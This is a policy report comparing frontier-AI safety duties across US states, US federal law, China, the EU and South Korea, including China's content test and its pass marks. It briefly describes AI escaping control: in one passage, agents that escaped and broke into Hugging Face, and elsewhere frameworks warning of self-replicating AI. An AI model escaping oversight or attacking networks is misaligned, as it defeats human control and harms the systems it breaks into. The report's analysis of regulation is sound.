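Only California's attorney general can enforce the duties to publish and report, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company with $600 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about fifteen hours. Penalties for several violations could add up to more, and a public lawsuit over a broken safety promise might cost the company more than the fine.

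A larger weakness of SB 53 than its penalties is that each developer chooses the standard it must write and follow. A company with a lax framework can comply as fully as one with a strict framework, and the Act gives the state no power to hold back a model it considers unsafe. Publication puts some pressure on companies, because journalists, rivals and legislators can compare the frameworks. The duty is therefore real but procedural, and a Chinese equivalent would be a duty to disclose and follow a safety plan rather than a duty to pass a test.

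### New York, Illinois and the auditors

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025, little more than a week after Trump issued an order against state AI laws (PYMNTS, *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks*, 2026). She had already agreed with the legislature to change it, and the amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 brought the Act close to SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two laws now require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way.

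The main difference is who enforces the law. New York is creating an enforcement office inside its Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the department has broad powers to make rules as well as enforce them. New York could therefore make its requirements more specific without passing another law, so the two states' requirements may not stay identical for long. New York's attorney general can also enforce some obligations. When Hochul announced the law, she put the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

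According to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*, the new office can also approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for reporting incidents. If the United States and China ever agreed on what counts as an AI incident, this clause might let New York accept the federal definition instead of keeping its own.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further than either law by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. The six signatories of the Accord have promised something similar, but in Illinois it will be a legal duty. The audits also answer part of the objection to SB 53, since an auditor can tell whether a company follows its framework, but they would not settle whether the framework is strict enough.

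An audit is of little use if the auditor is incompetent or too close to the client. Two California bills from 2025 address this. AB 1405, as introduced, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. The original SB 813 would let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would be optional, but certified developers would have a defence against some lawsuits. Neither bill, in these versions, would require developers to test their models, so the bills concern how far an audit can be trusted and don't add to developers' duties.

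### A developer with $600 million in revenue

Suppose an American company earned $600 million in 2025 and continues to earn that much each year. It has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, offers it nationwide, and has not signed the Accord. Its binding safety duties accumulate as follows.

| From | What the company must do | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Today | Publish a safety framework, update it yearly and follow it; publish a report with each new frontier model, including its risk assessments; send assessments and incident reports to the state; protect whistleblowers | California's SB 53 |
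| 1 January 2027 | Meet matching framework and report duties in New York; report incidents to the new office there; follow any rules the state issues | New York's RAISE Act |
| 2028 | Undergo an independent audit every year | Illinois's SB 315 |

The table contains no federal law. The company may show its model to the government under the June order, sign an agreement with CAISI or copy the Accord's four layers, but no authority can penalise it for doing none of these.

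The company's obligations change sharply at the thresholds. If it had $400 million in revenue, California would still require the basic transparency report but not a published framework. If it had $600 million in revenue but trained its model with half the threshold amount of computation, it would have no obligations under SB 53, however dangerous the model turned out to be. Training computation is a rough guide to capability, and it becomes less reliable as developers learn to get more capability from the same amount of computation.

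### Congress and the state laws

The federal government could still override the state laws in the table by passing a law on the same subject, which is called preemption. States may go beyond the federal law if it is a "floor" but not if it is a "ceiling".

Congress has so far refused to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on them. On 11 December 2025 Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states whose laws the administration considered onerous. Four days later Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wrote that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*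 (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. Butler's group responded that the FTC had no authority to preempt state law either.

Butler's argument is sound, since none of these measures is a statute, but federal pressure can change state law without preempting it. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, a Republican legislator proposed a bill with thresholds much like California's. The White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared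 a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

The Great American AI Act, a draft its sponsors circulated in June 2026, would have put the substance of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law. According to the sponsors' guide, it would "federalize" them. In a statement carried by ArcaMax, Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the existing floor into a federal ceiling. In July, two of the sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by the size of the developer. Like the earlier draft, it would bar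 states from adding obligations in those areas.

Since the midterm elections, the proposals have moved towards a federal minimum that states may exceed. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would preserve state laws more protective than the bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without him. Also on 19 November, two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The bill would set "a floor – not a ceiling" and create civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety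 Legislation* (2026).

Anthropic has shown members of Congress its own draft AI safety bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a near-term catastrophic risk, but it would override some state laws. Because Anthropic would be subject to these rules, the draft is better evidence of what a large developer would accept than of what Congress will pass.

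None of this is law. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that legislators had not agreed on whether to preempt state laws or on a final bill's core ideas. The Democrats take over both chambers in January with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, and they are well short of that, so a binding federal duty probably requires Trump's signature.

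### A national floor that Washington does not control

State law can already look like a national floor. The largest American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, exceed both of California's thresholds. A company that has to write a safety framework for California has little reason to run a second, looser safety process for the rest of the country, and anyone can read the framework online. New York matched California's terms, and the sponsors of the main federal bills started from the state laws. On this reading, California's SB 53 defines an American developer's duties, and a comparison that left them out would misstate the rules that leading companies operate under.

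The same state laws are nearly useless to a negotiator. Butler argues that a president cannot abolish a state law. If so, he cannot pledge one to a foreign government either. A Chinese official would have good reason to doubt an American offer based on a statute that the White House might be challenging in court.

In Miami, Trump could offer China the voluntary review under his June order, CAISI's experience with testing, and the example of the Accord. He would need a law from Congress before he could offer a binding duty.

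## Establishing what China requires

China has binding national rules on AI, which the United States largely lacks, but it wrote most of them to control what AI services tell the public. Before offering a chatbot to Chinese users, a company must assess the chatbot's safety, file with the government and, in practice, pass a standard test. The test has no section on building weapons, breaking into networks or escaping human control. The other Chinese texts that name those dangers are mostly guidance, drafts or plans.

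China has no single AI law, as the business news outlet Caixin pointed out on 4 November 2026. It has more than half a dozen binding national regulations instead, according to *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026). Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, says this is deliberate. Officials issue a narrow rule on one problem, reuse its tools in the next rule and leave the details to technical standards, a method they call "small, fast, flexible".

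### How a chatbot gets to market

The most important of these regulations is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the CAC and six other central government agencies issued and which took effect on 15 August 2023. It applies to anyone who uses a generative AI model of any size to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including companies that sell access through a programming interface.

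Every such provider must train on lawfully sourced data, label generated images and video, protect what users type in and run a channel for complaints. If it discovers illegal content, it must stop the output, correct the fault (for example, by retraining the model) and report to the authorities. Article 4 forbids content such as incitement to subvert the state, ethnic hatred, discrimination and breaches of privacy.

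Whether a service can launch depends on Article 17, which requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. The Measures do not define that phrase, but it probably covers a chatbot that will discuss anything with millions of people.

In practice, a filing has worked much like a licence, though on paper it is not one. Sheehan recounts that some companies waited several months to learn whether regulators would let them go ahead, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) calls the system a licensing regime.

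The developer does much of the assessing itself. The National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), usually called TC260-003, allows the developer to run the tests in-house or hire an outside agency. The developer submits the report when it files, and officials review the results. Article 19 of the Measures also requires the developer to explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors who ask.

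Under Article 21, regulators must first apply the penalties in other statutes, including the Cybersecurity Law, whose amended version has been in force since January 2026. If those statutes set no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service, which probably worries a chatbot company more than a fine would.

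### A recommended standard that companies can hardly ignore

The Measures require an assessment but do not define what counts as passing. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) provides that definition. This national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, was developed from TC260-003 and took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so it binds companies only if the filing procedure requires them to meet it.

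There is fairly good evidence that the filing procedure does this. TC260-003 described itself as supporting the Interim Measures and told providers to use its assessment method when they filed. The introduction to the 2025 standard says it supports filing, registration and testing, primarily for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which are the same services Article 17 covers. Sheehan also says that models must meet the standard's 90 percent pass mark.

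The 90 percent rule should therefore count as binding in effect. The case for treating the rest of the test as binding is weaker. The rule is in the main text, in a clause that uses "shall", while the size of the question banks, the samples and the refusal rates appear only in an appendix marked "for reference". TC260 put the question banks in the main body of the 2024 document. A company could now argue that it had shown a 90 percent pass rate by another reasonable method, and an official might accept that.

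The standard's translators at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, also think it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud did, however, help draft the standard.

### The numbers for one model

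Suppose a company has built a text-only chatbot and follows only the appendix's minimum recommendations. It writes 2,000 questions designed to draw out unacceptable answers, another 500 that the model must refuse and another 500 that it must not refuse. It then draws a random sample from each set.

| Test | Questions sampled | Pass mark | What the model can get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, with people as judges | 1,000 of 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable | 100 unacceptable answers |
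| Safe answers, with software as judge | 1,000 of 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable | 100 unacceptable answers |
| Questions it must refuse | 300 of 500 | At least 95% refused | 15 questions answered |
| Questions it must not refuse | 300 of 500 | At most 5% refused | 15 questions refused |

An acceptable answer contains none of 31 listed types of risk. The test applies to the model's raw output, before any outside filter is applied, so a company cannot use keyword blocking to pass a model that gives unacceptable answers.

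The last row prevents a different trick, in which a model produces very few unacceptable answers by refusing every awkward question. The questions it must not refuse cover China's political system, history, culture and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. The developer has to train the model to discuss these subjects within the limits, which is harder than training it to avoid them.

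Before training a model, the company must sample each source of training data and reject any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". The appendix also requires people to check at least 4,000 items of each kind of training data, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent of those items must be free of such content.

These requirements are detailed by international standards. China has standardised its content tests down to the number of questions, and it expects companies to update the question banks every month. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) calls AI tests in both countries "nascent, largely nonstandardized", which seems right for extreme risks but not for China's content tests.

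### What the 31 risks leave out

The standard sorts its risks into five groups and recommends a minimum number of questions for each type of risk. Multiplying that minimum by the number of risk types in a group gives the fewest questions the group can have in the bank of 2,000.

| Group | Types of risk | Minimum questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 400 | Subversion, separatism, promotion of terrorism, pornography |
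| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 100 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 140 | Defamation, breach of privacy, danger to health |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | 40 | Grossly inaccurate medical information |

The minimums add up to 1,130, and the company chooses the subjects of the other 870 questions.

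By this count the test is less political than its reputation, but the count understates the role of politics. Three of the 31 types are plainly political: inciting subversion, harming the nation's security or image, and undermining national unity. They account for only 150 of the required questions, a third as many as discrimination. But a cautious company will probably use many of its spare questions on the subjects most likely to get it into trouble, and the questions that the model must not refuse also cover Chinese politics. According to Sheehan, the primary goal of the underlying rules was to stop public models from breaching China's controls on information. The academics Zou and Zhang likewise find the Measures particularly concerned with the safety of information content.

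None of the 31 types concerns help with weapons, help with cyberattacks or loss of control. A recipe for a nerve agent might still fail as a danger to someone's health, or under the catch-all for content that other laws prohibit. But the testers would judge the text of single answers, as in the state academy's benchmark, and not how much help the model gave. The standard's security clauses have the company look for hidden backdoors in the model and watch for malicious inputs. These steps protect the model from hackers but don't address the harm it could do to other networks.

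TC260-003 had included one sentence telling providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to focus on the possible use of generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The final standard has no such warning in its requirements or its list of risks. The omission matters less because the sentence never came with a test or a pass mark, although TC260 could have added one to it.

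Adding weapons to the list would not be enough to test for them well, because the 90 percent pass mark applies to all the risks combined. Suppose TC260 made nerve agents the thirty-second type, with 50 questions out of 2,000. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model that gave a usable recipe every time, and behaved perfectly otherwise, would score 97.5 percent and pass. The refusal test has the same weakness. If 20 of its 500 questions were on nerve agents, a sample of 300 would contain about 12, and a model could answer all of them and still pass, because the test allows 15 wrong answers. Averaging may be tolerable for rude or biased remarks, where each failure does limited harm, but even one usable answer about a weapon may be unacceptable.

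### Chinese texts that name frontier risks

Chinese officials have written about these dangers repeatedly, but mostly in texts with less legal force than the rules on content.

| Text | Main concern | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, expanded in 2025) | Includes loss of control | Guidance |
| Policy on AI agents (May 2026) | Includes "operational loss of control" | Government policy, with unclear penalties |
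| National standard on agent safety | Safety of AI agents | In drafting; mandatory once in force |
| Labelling rules | People mistaking AI content for real content | Binding |
| Rules on human-like AI services (July 2026) | Psychological harm to users | Binding |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law (January 2026) | Security of networks | Binding |
| Additions to the export-control list (October 2026) | Transfer of strong models abroad | Draft, but registration already binding |
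| Comprehensive AI legislation | AI from development to use | Planned |

The Governance Framework has the boldest language. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Standard, the 2024 version said that nobody could rule out a future AI that obtained resources by itself, replicated itself and competed with humans for control. The 2025 version, which the CAC released, added that such an AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence. It also made "preventing loss of control" part of a governance principle, which an expert commentary on the CAC's website linked to threats to human survival. So Chinese regulators have put in writing a fear that Trump calls a hoax. But the framework describes risks and principles, and regulators cannot suspend a service for falling short of those principles.

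The May 2026 policy from the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry covers agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with less supervision than a chatbot needs. Developers are to get better at detecting an agent's improper behaviour, blocking it and recovering afterwards. Users are to keep the final say over decisions. The Standard says that the rules "require" these improvements but that the policy "calls on" developers to guard against other risks, and it mentions no test or penalty. A duty to improve is difficult to enforce, since almost any company can show that it has improved something. It is therefore safer to treat the policy as guidance until a regulator penalises a company under it.

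The mandatory standard on agent safety could matter far more. It would have legal force on its own, whereas it is debatable whether the filing procedure gives GB/T 45654-2025 such force. Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, an AI safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, told Reuters that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world. But China has only begun drafting it, and the history of TC260-003 is a reason to wait for the final text.

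In July, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities had also started to build a safety benchmark for large models. Its stated targets include data leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that models present confidently. Neither is the kind of frontier risk that worried the American reporter on Air Force One.

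China's newer binding rules still focus on content and users. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes an "end-to-end" system for labelling AI-generated content and strict rules for companion chatbots. These rules impose real duties and address harms that Americans worry about too, but they have little to do with whether a model can take down a power grid.

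### An export list with a threshold for large models

The Chinese text that comes closest to defining a frontier model is a proposed export control. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's export control list. The Straits Times reports that the restrictions would cover the core technology of models that are trained on "important data" and have at least 2 trillion parameters, or that rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance and usage. "Important data" roughly means information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both meet the parameter threshold.

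The restrictions are still a draft, but part of the announcement took effect immediately. Companies must now register exports of any of the 40 technologies in advance, including exports already under way, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. ChinaTalk found no similar registration scheme in earlier revisions of the list and thinks Beijing wants better data before deciding what to license.

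The commerce ministry defended the plan on safety grounds. A spokesperson mentioned attacks on critical infrastructure by "non-state actors" and said that the controls would help to "ensure that AI remains under human control". But the proposal exempts open-source technology that is already public, which is what a criminal group could most easily obtain. It also places no limit on what a company does inside China with a model covered by the controls. More obviously, it would give Beijing control over who gets China's best technology. The list is evidence that Chinese officials can write a threshold for the largest models when they want one, and they may reuse that threshold in a safety rule.

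On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, promised faster work on a comprehensive law. The Vietnamese news site Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý* reports that he spoke of safety standards for the whole life of a model. He also said that developers must manage risks better and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Companies would get transition periods and room to experiment sector by sector. Wang was describing an intention, but if it becomes law with penalties, China will impose duties on frontier developers that it does not impose today.

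### Models that never reach the public

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop and use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train the most capable model in the country and use it to write code for its own engineers without assessing or filing it under these rules. General laws on data and network security would still apply to the laboratory.

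The exemption makes sense for a rule about content. A subversive poem that only the developer's staff can read does not threaten the state's control of information, so the regulator can wait until the company launches a service. Waiting is riskier for loss of control, because a model can break out or attack a network while its developer is still testing it. The Standard mentions that escaped OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July. A Chinese company could have the same accident with a model it never had to file.

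Chinese officials seem aware of the danger. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. The CAC's filing rules do not cover models at the testing stage. The agent policy may cover them, and a law on the whole life of a model presumably would.

It is less clear whether the Measures cover companies that sell only to other businesses, because they do not specify how many business customers make a "public". Sheehan notes that some firms looked at the filing requirements and switched from generative AI to industrial applications, which suggests that they expected lighter treatment there.

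The other group is developers of open-weight models, the kind of model China's leading companies favour. The Measures define a provider as someone who uses generative AI to provide a service, and posting a file for others to download is arguably not a service. On that reading, the duty to file would fall on whoever runs the model for the public. The gap may be small in practice, because a developer that also runs its own public chatbot has to file the chatbot. Since the standard tests raw output, a model that passes will keep its trained caution in the published version. But filing does not stop users from removing that caution with further training.

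### Trump's claim that China has no guardrails

Trump has repeatedly described China as a country without restrictions on AI. In a Fox News interview in September 2026, he said that "China doesn't have guardrails" and that "President Xi is the guardrail", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist*. Financial Express' *China has no guardrails* quotes him repeating the claim on CBS's *60 Minutes*, in an interview broadcast on 8 November, with the words "And China has no guardrails, by the way." Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* reports that the interviewer, Ross Douthat, objected that Beijing had the guardrails of a totalitarian state, and that Trump replied that whatever Xi says there is law.

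Taken literally, the claim is false. Sheehan calls China's AI regulations the "most extensive and burdensome" in the world and judges them far more demanding than Trump's June order. He is not neutral, since he favours well-designed regulation in the United States, but the legal texts support him on this point. The Interim Measures bind companies nationwide, regulators can suspend a service that breaks them, and the associated test has a pass mark. No American federal law does any of this for a general-purpose chatbot.

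Trump's claim is stronger if "guardrails" means protection against the most extreme dangers. The filing test does not measure whether a model can help build a weapon or break into a network, and the Chinese texts that discuss loss of control have little or no binding force yet. But American federal law has the same gaps, so this definition does not support a contrast between the two countries.

His remark about Xi also has some merit. Chinese rules leave officials a great deal of discretion. Article 17 does not define "social mobilization," and companies have spent months waiting for an answer. The Standard recounts that in 2023 Chinese companies delayed launches for months while the CAC finished its rules. Officials who can hold back a chatbot over its politics could probably hold back a dangerous model too, even if no rule mentioned the danger. This discretion is a kind of guardrail, but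 a foreign government cannot rely on it because officials could also use it to let the model through.

Trump uses the claim mainly to argue that regulation would put the United States in "a deep second position". China's experience fits that argument poorly. Its best models were far behind when the Measures took effect in 2023, but Sheehan writes that they had largely caught up by 2026, despite the delays. He attributes this to Chinese talent, strong technology companies, and partly to regulators who wrote narrow rules and learned from frequent meetings with developers, rather than to the rules themselves.

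China's experience shows that a country can regulate AI heavily and still compete, but it is weaker evidence about guardrails for frontier risks. Chinese companies had to train their models to be careful about separatism and discrimination, which took time and money but left the models about as good at mathematics and programming. A rule that made a developer withhold its best model because it was too good at hacking might set the developer back much more. None of the Chinese safety rules now in force clearly does that, so China has not yet tested whether it could compete under such a rule.

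## Comparing the duties across the United States, China, the European Union and South Korea

American and Chinese rules on AI differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which differences matter. Comparing them with rules in the European Union (EU) and South Korea helps, since both have binding laws aimed at the most capable models. A duty that appears in EU, South Korean and American state law is a plausible candidate for a wider baseline, whether or not China has it.

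### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, which developers build into many different products. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider of such a model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, this is a risk specific to a model's high-impact capabilities. It must have a significant effect on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to such things as public health, security or fundamental rights, and it must be able to spread at scale. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure.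 The Commission can amend the criteria as the technology develops, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk.

Since 2 August 2025 these providers have had to notify the Commission and meet four further duties. RGPD's *Article 55* gives the wording of the main ones. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including documented adversarial testing. It must assess and reduce systemic risks from developing, selling or using the model. It must also track and report serious incidents. *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026) describes the fourth duty, which is to protect the model and its facilities from cyberattack. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin fining these providers in August 2026. A fine can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or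 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, covers nerve agents and models that escape their developers' control, neither of which Article 55 mentions. Its safety and security chapter requires every signatory to analyse four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber capabilities; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. A signatory also writes a safety framework, sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model and, in many cases, brings in outside evaluators, but the public receives summaries at most.

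Companies don't have to sign the Code, but those that refuse still have the duty behind it. Under the version of *Article 55* on euaiact.com, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. China's GB/T 45654-2025 is similar, since it is only a recommended standard but companies can hardly ignore it. The EU arrangement is easier for an outsider to understand because the Act sets out what a company must do if it follows neither a code nor a standard, while in China this has to be inferred from how the filing procedure works.

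### What South Korea requires

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Under Article 32, developers of frontier AI must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of the system, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety accidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) adds that operators may need measures to protect users.

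As 김 explains, South Korea's duties apply only if a system was trained with at least 10^26 operations, uses the most advanced AI technology, and threatens broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or basic rights. South Korean officials took the 10^26 threshold partly from the reporting rule in Biden's executive order, which Trump has since rescinded.

*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports officials' claim that no other country had put safety duties for frontier AI into law. The claim holds only if US states and the EU are excluded. California's SB 53 took effect three weeks before South Korea's law, and the EU's duties almost six months before it.

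In early 2026 no South Korean model had reached the threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations to train and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took 3.8 × 10^26. Based on these rough estimates, South Korea's strictest AI duty probably applied, at first, to a few American companies.

South Korea's enforcement has been light so far. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, the ministry is generally delaying investigations and fines for at least a year, except where a system has caused serious social harm such as loss of life. The maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won, about $20,000, which a company with $600 million in annual revenue takes in about every eighteen minutes. The ministry's power to order a company to correct or suspend a system is probably a more serious threat than the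 fine.

The details of Article 32 were also unsettled in the summer. On 24 August the Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, commented on a draft notice about how to carry out the safety duties and asked the ministry to hold it back until work on revising the Act was finished. South Korea's rules count as binding because an authority can enforce them, but in their first year they have mostly served as notice of what companies should prepare for.

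The Act has separate transparency rules that apply to models of any size. Providers must tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI and must label what it produces.

### Nine duties in five columns

In the table, "voluntary" includes official guidance and promises by companies. "General" means a binding law covers the subject without naming it. "None" in the last column means one side has no text on the duty, or the two sides apply it to different risks.

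| Duty | US federal law | US states | China | EU | South Korea | US–China overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Absent | Binding | Absent | Voluntary | Absent | None |
| Testing before release | Voluntary | Binding | Binding | Binding | Binding (general) | None |
| Tests for biological, chemical and cyber misuse | Voluntary | Binding | Voluntary | Binding (general) | Binding (general) | Shared wording |
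| Tests for loss of control | Voluntary | Binding | Voluntary | Binding (general) | Binding (general) | Shared wording |
| Protection of model weights | Voluntary | Binding | Voluntary | Binding | Absent | Shared wording |
| Incident reporting | Absent | Binding | Binding | Binding | Binding (general) | None |
| Outside audit | Voluntary | Binding from 2028 | Absent | Voluntary | Absent | None |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | Voluntary | Binding | Binding | Binding | Binding | Shared wording; similar duty with state law |
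| Content control | Absent | Absent | Binding | Absent | Absent | None |

Testing before release, incident reporting and labelling are binding in four of the five columns. Tests for dangerous misuse and for loss of control are binding in three. The US federal column has no binding entries, so the United States government is the outlier on most rows, more so than China.

Two jurisdictions can have the same mark in the table but different duties, as the testing row shows. American states and China both have a binding duty, yet the overlap is "none". California lets a large developer choose its own tests for catastrophic risk, while China sets a test for forbidden content. A developer could do excellent testing for one authority without producing any results relevant to the other. Incident reporting differs in a similar way, since California's covers dangerous failures of a model, while the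 Interim Measures require a report when a service produces illegal content.

China offers little to compare on misuse. TC260 dropped its sentence about weapons from the final standard, which leaves mainly the state academy's benchmark. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the academy later moved hazardous chemicals from "content security" to a category of bottom lines or red lines. The benchmark still tests content, although the new label sounds more serious.

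The evidence for "shared wording" is somewhat better on loss of control. China's Governance Framework discusses the danger at length, and the White House Accord commits six companies to monitoring whether their models behave as intended. But no national authority in either country can penalise a developer for failing to test for it.

The United States and China overlap unevenly on protecting model weights. American companies promised the Biden White House in 2023 that they would guard their weights, and California now makes large developers explain how they do it. In China, Siddiqui and colleagues found a standards body that wanted providers to keep training and public use of a model in separate environments, and a Tencent report on preventing leaks. Both governments have reason to fear criminals stealing a powerful model. But many leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so those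 weights can't be protected from theft.

This report rates the overlap on outside audits lower than the 2024 study did, which called it moderate, because the Chinese documents cited as evidence did not make such audits a duty. An Alibaba paper recommended a neutral third party for companies unable to do the evaluation themselves, and a scholars' draft law let developers choose between an outsider and their own staff.

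Labelling is the closest match in the table. China requires providers to put both visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content. California's AI Transparency Act, a separate law from SB 53, requires generative services with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden mark in their images, video and audio. Legislators set it to take effect in August 2026. Both laws address the problem of people mistaking synthetic content for real content, and authorities can enforce both. They differ on text, visible labels and small services, so "similar duty" is the safer grade. If the row covered only hidden marks in images, video and audio from large services, there would be a fair case for "equivalent duty".

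A labelling duty would be a shared guardrail of a kind, though it would not address concerns about pathogens. It also depends on US state law, because at the federal level the United States has only companies' pledges on labelling.

The last row is the least likely to change. Every jurisdiction in the table bans some material, such as sexual images of children, but only in China must a general chatbot meet political content rules before launch. The US Constitution's protection of speech would make a similar federal rule very hard to defend.

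California, New York, the EU and South Korea all require developers of the largest models to assess severe risks and report them to an authority. They differ mainly in how much the public gets to see. These shared duties may be the closest thing frontier AI has to standard guardrails, but neither the US federal government nor China has adopted them.

### One model in all these places

The American developer from the earlier example, with $600 million in revenue, used 2 × 10^26 operations to train its new model. The company keeps the weights private and offers the model as a chatbot that also makes images, with millions of users in each market.

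| Where | Does the model cross the threshold? | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | There is no binding threshold | Nothing, though it may offer the model for government review |
| California, and New York from January 2027 | Yes, at twice the figure for computation, and with enough revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish risk assessments, report incidents; in California, also mark images |
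| Illinois, from 2028 | Yes | Undergo an outside audit every year |
| China | Computation is irrelevant; a public chatbot is enough | Pass the content test, file before launch, label output |
| EU | Yes, at twenty times the figure | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report incidents, secure the model, label output |
| South Korea | Yes on computation; the other two conditions are open to argument | Label output; if all three conditions hold, also assess risks, monitor accidents and submit results |

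The South Korean entry is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Grok 4 took two and a half times as much computation as the company's model. By the end of 2026, the company could argue that its model no longer uses the most advanced technology and so falls outside Article 32. The ministry could answer that the company has found a way to reach the same level with less computation. Nobody has settled this point in public.

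The company may also need a representative in South Korea if it has no office there. Its total revenue is below the threshold of about $662 million, but the International Trade Administration lists a separate threshold of $6.6 million in revenue from AI services, which the company easily exceeds.

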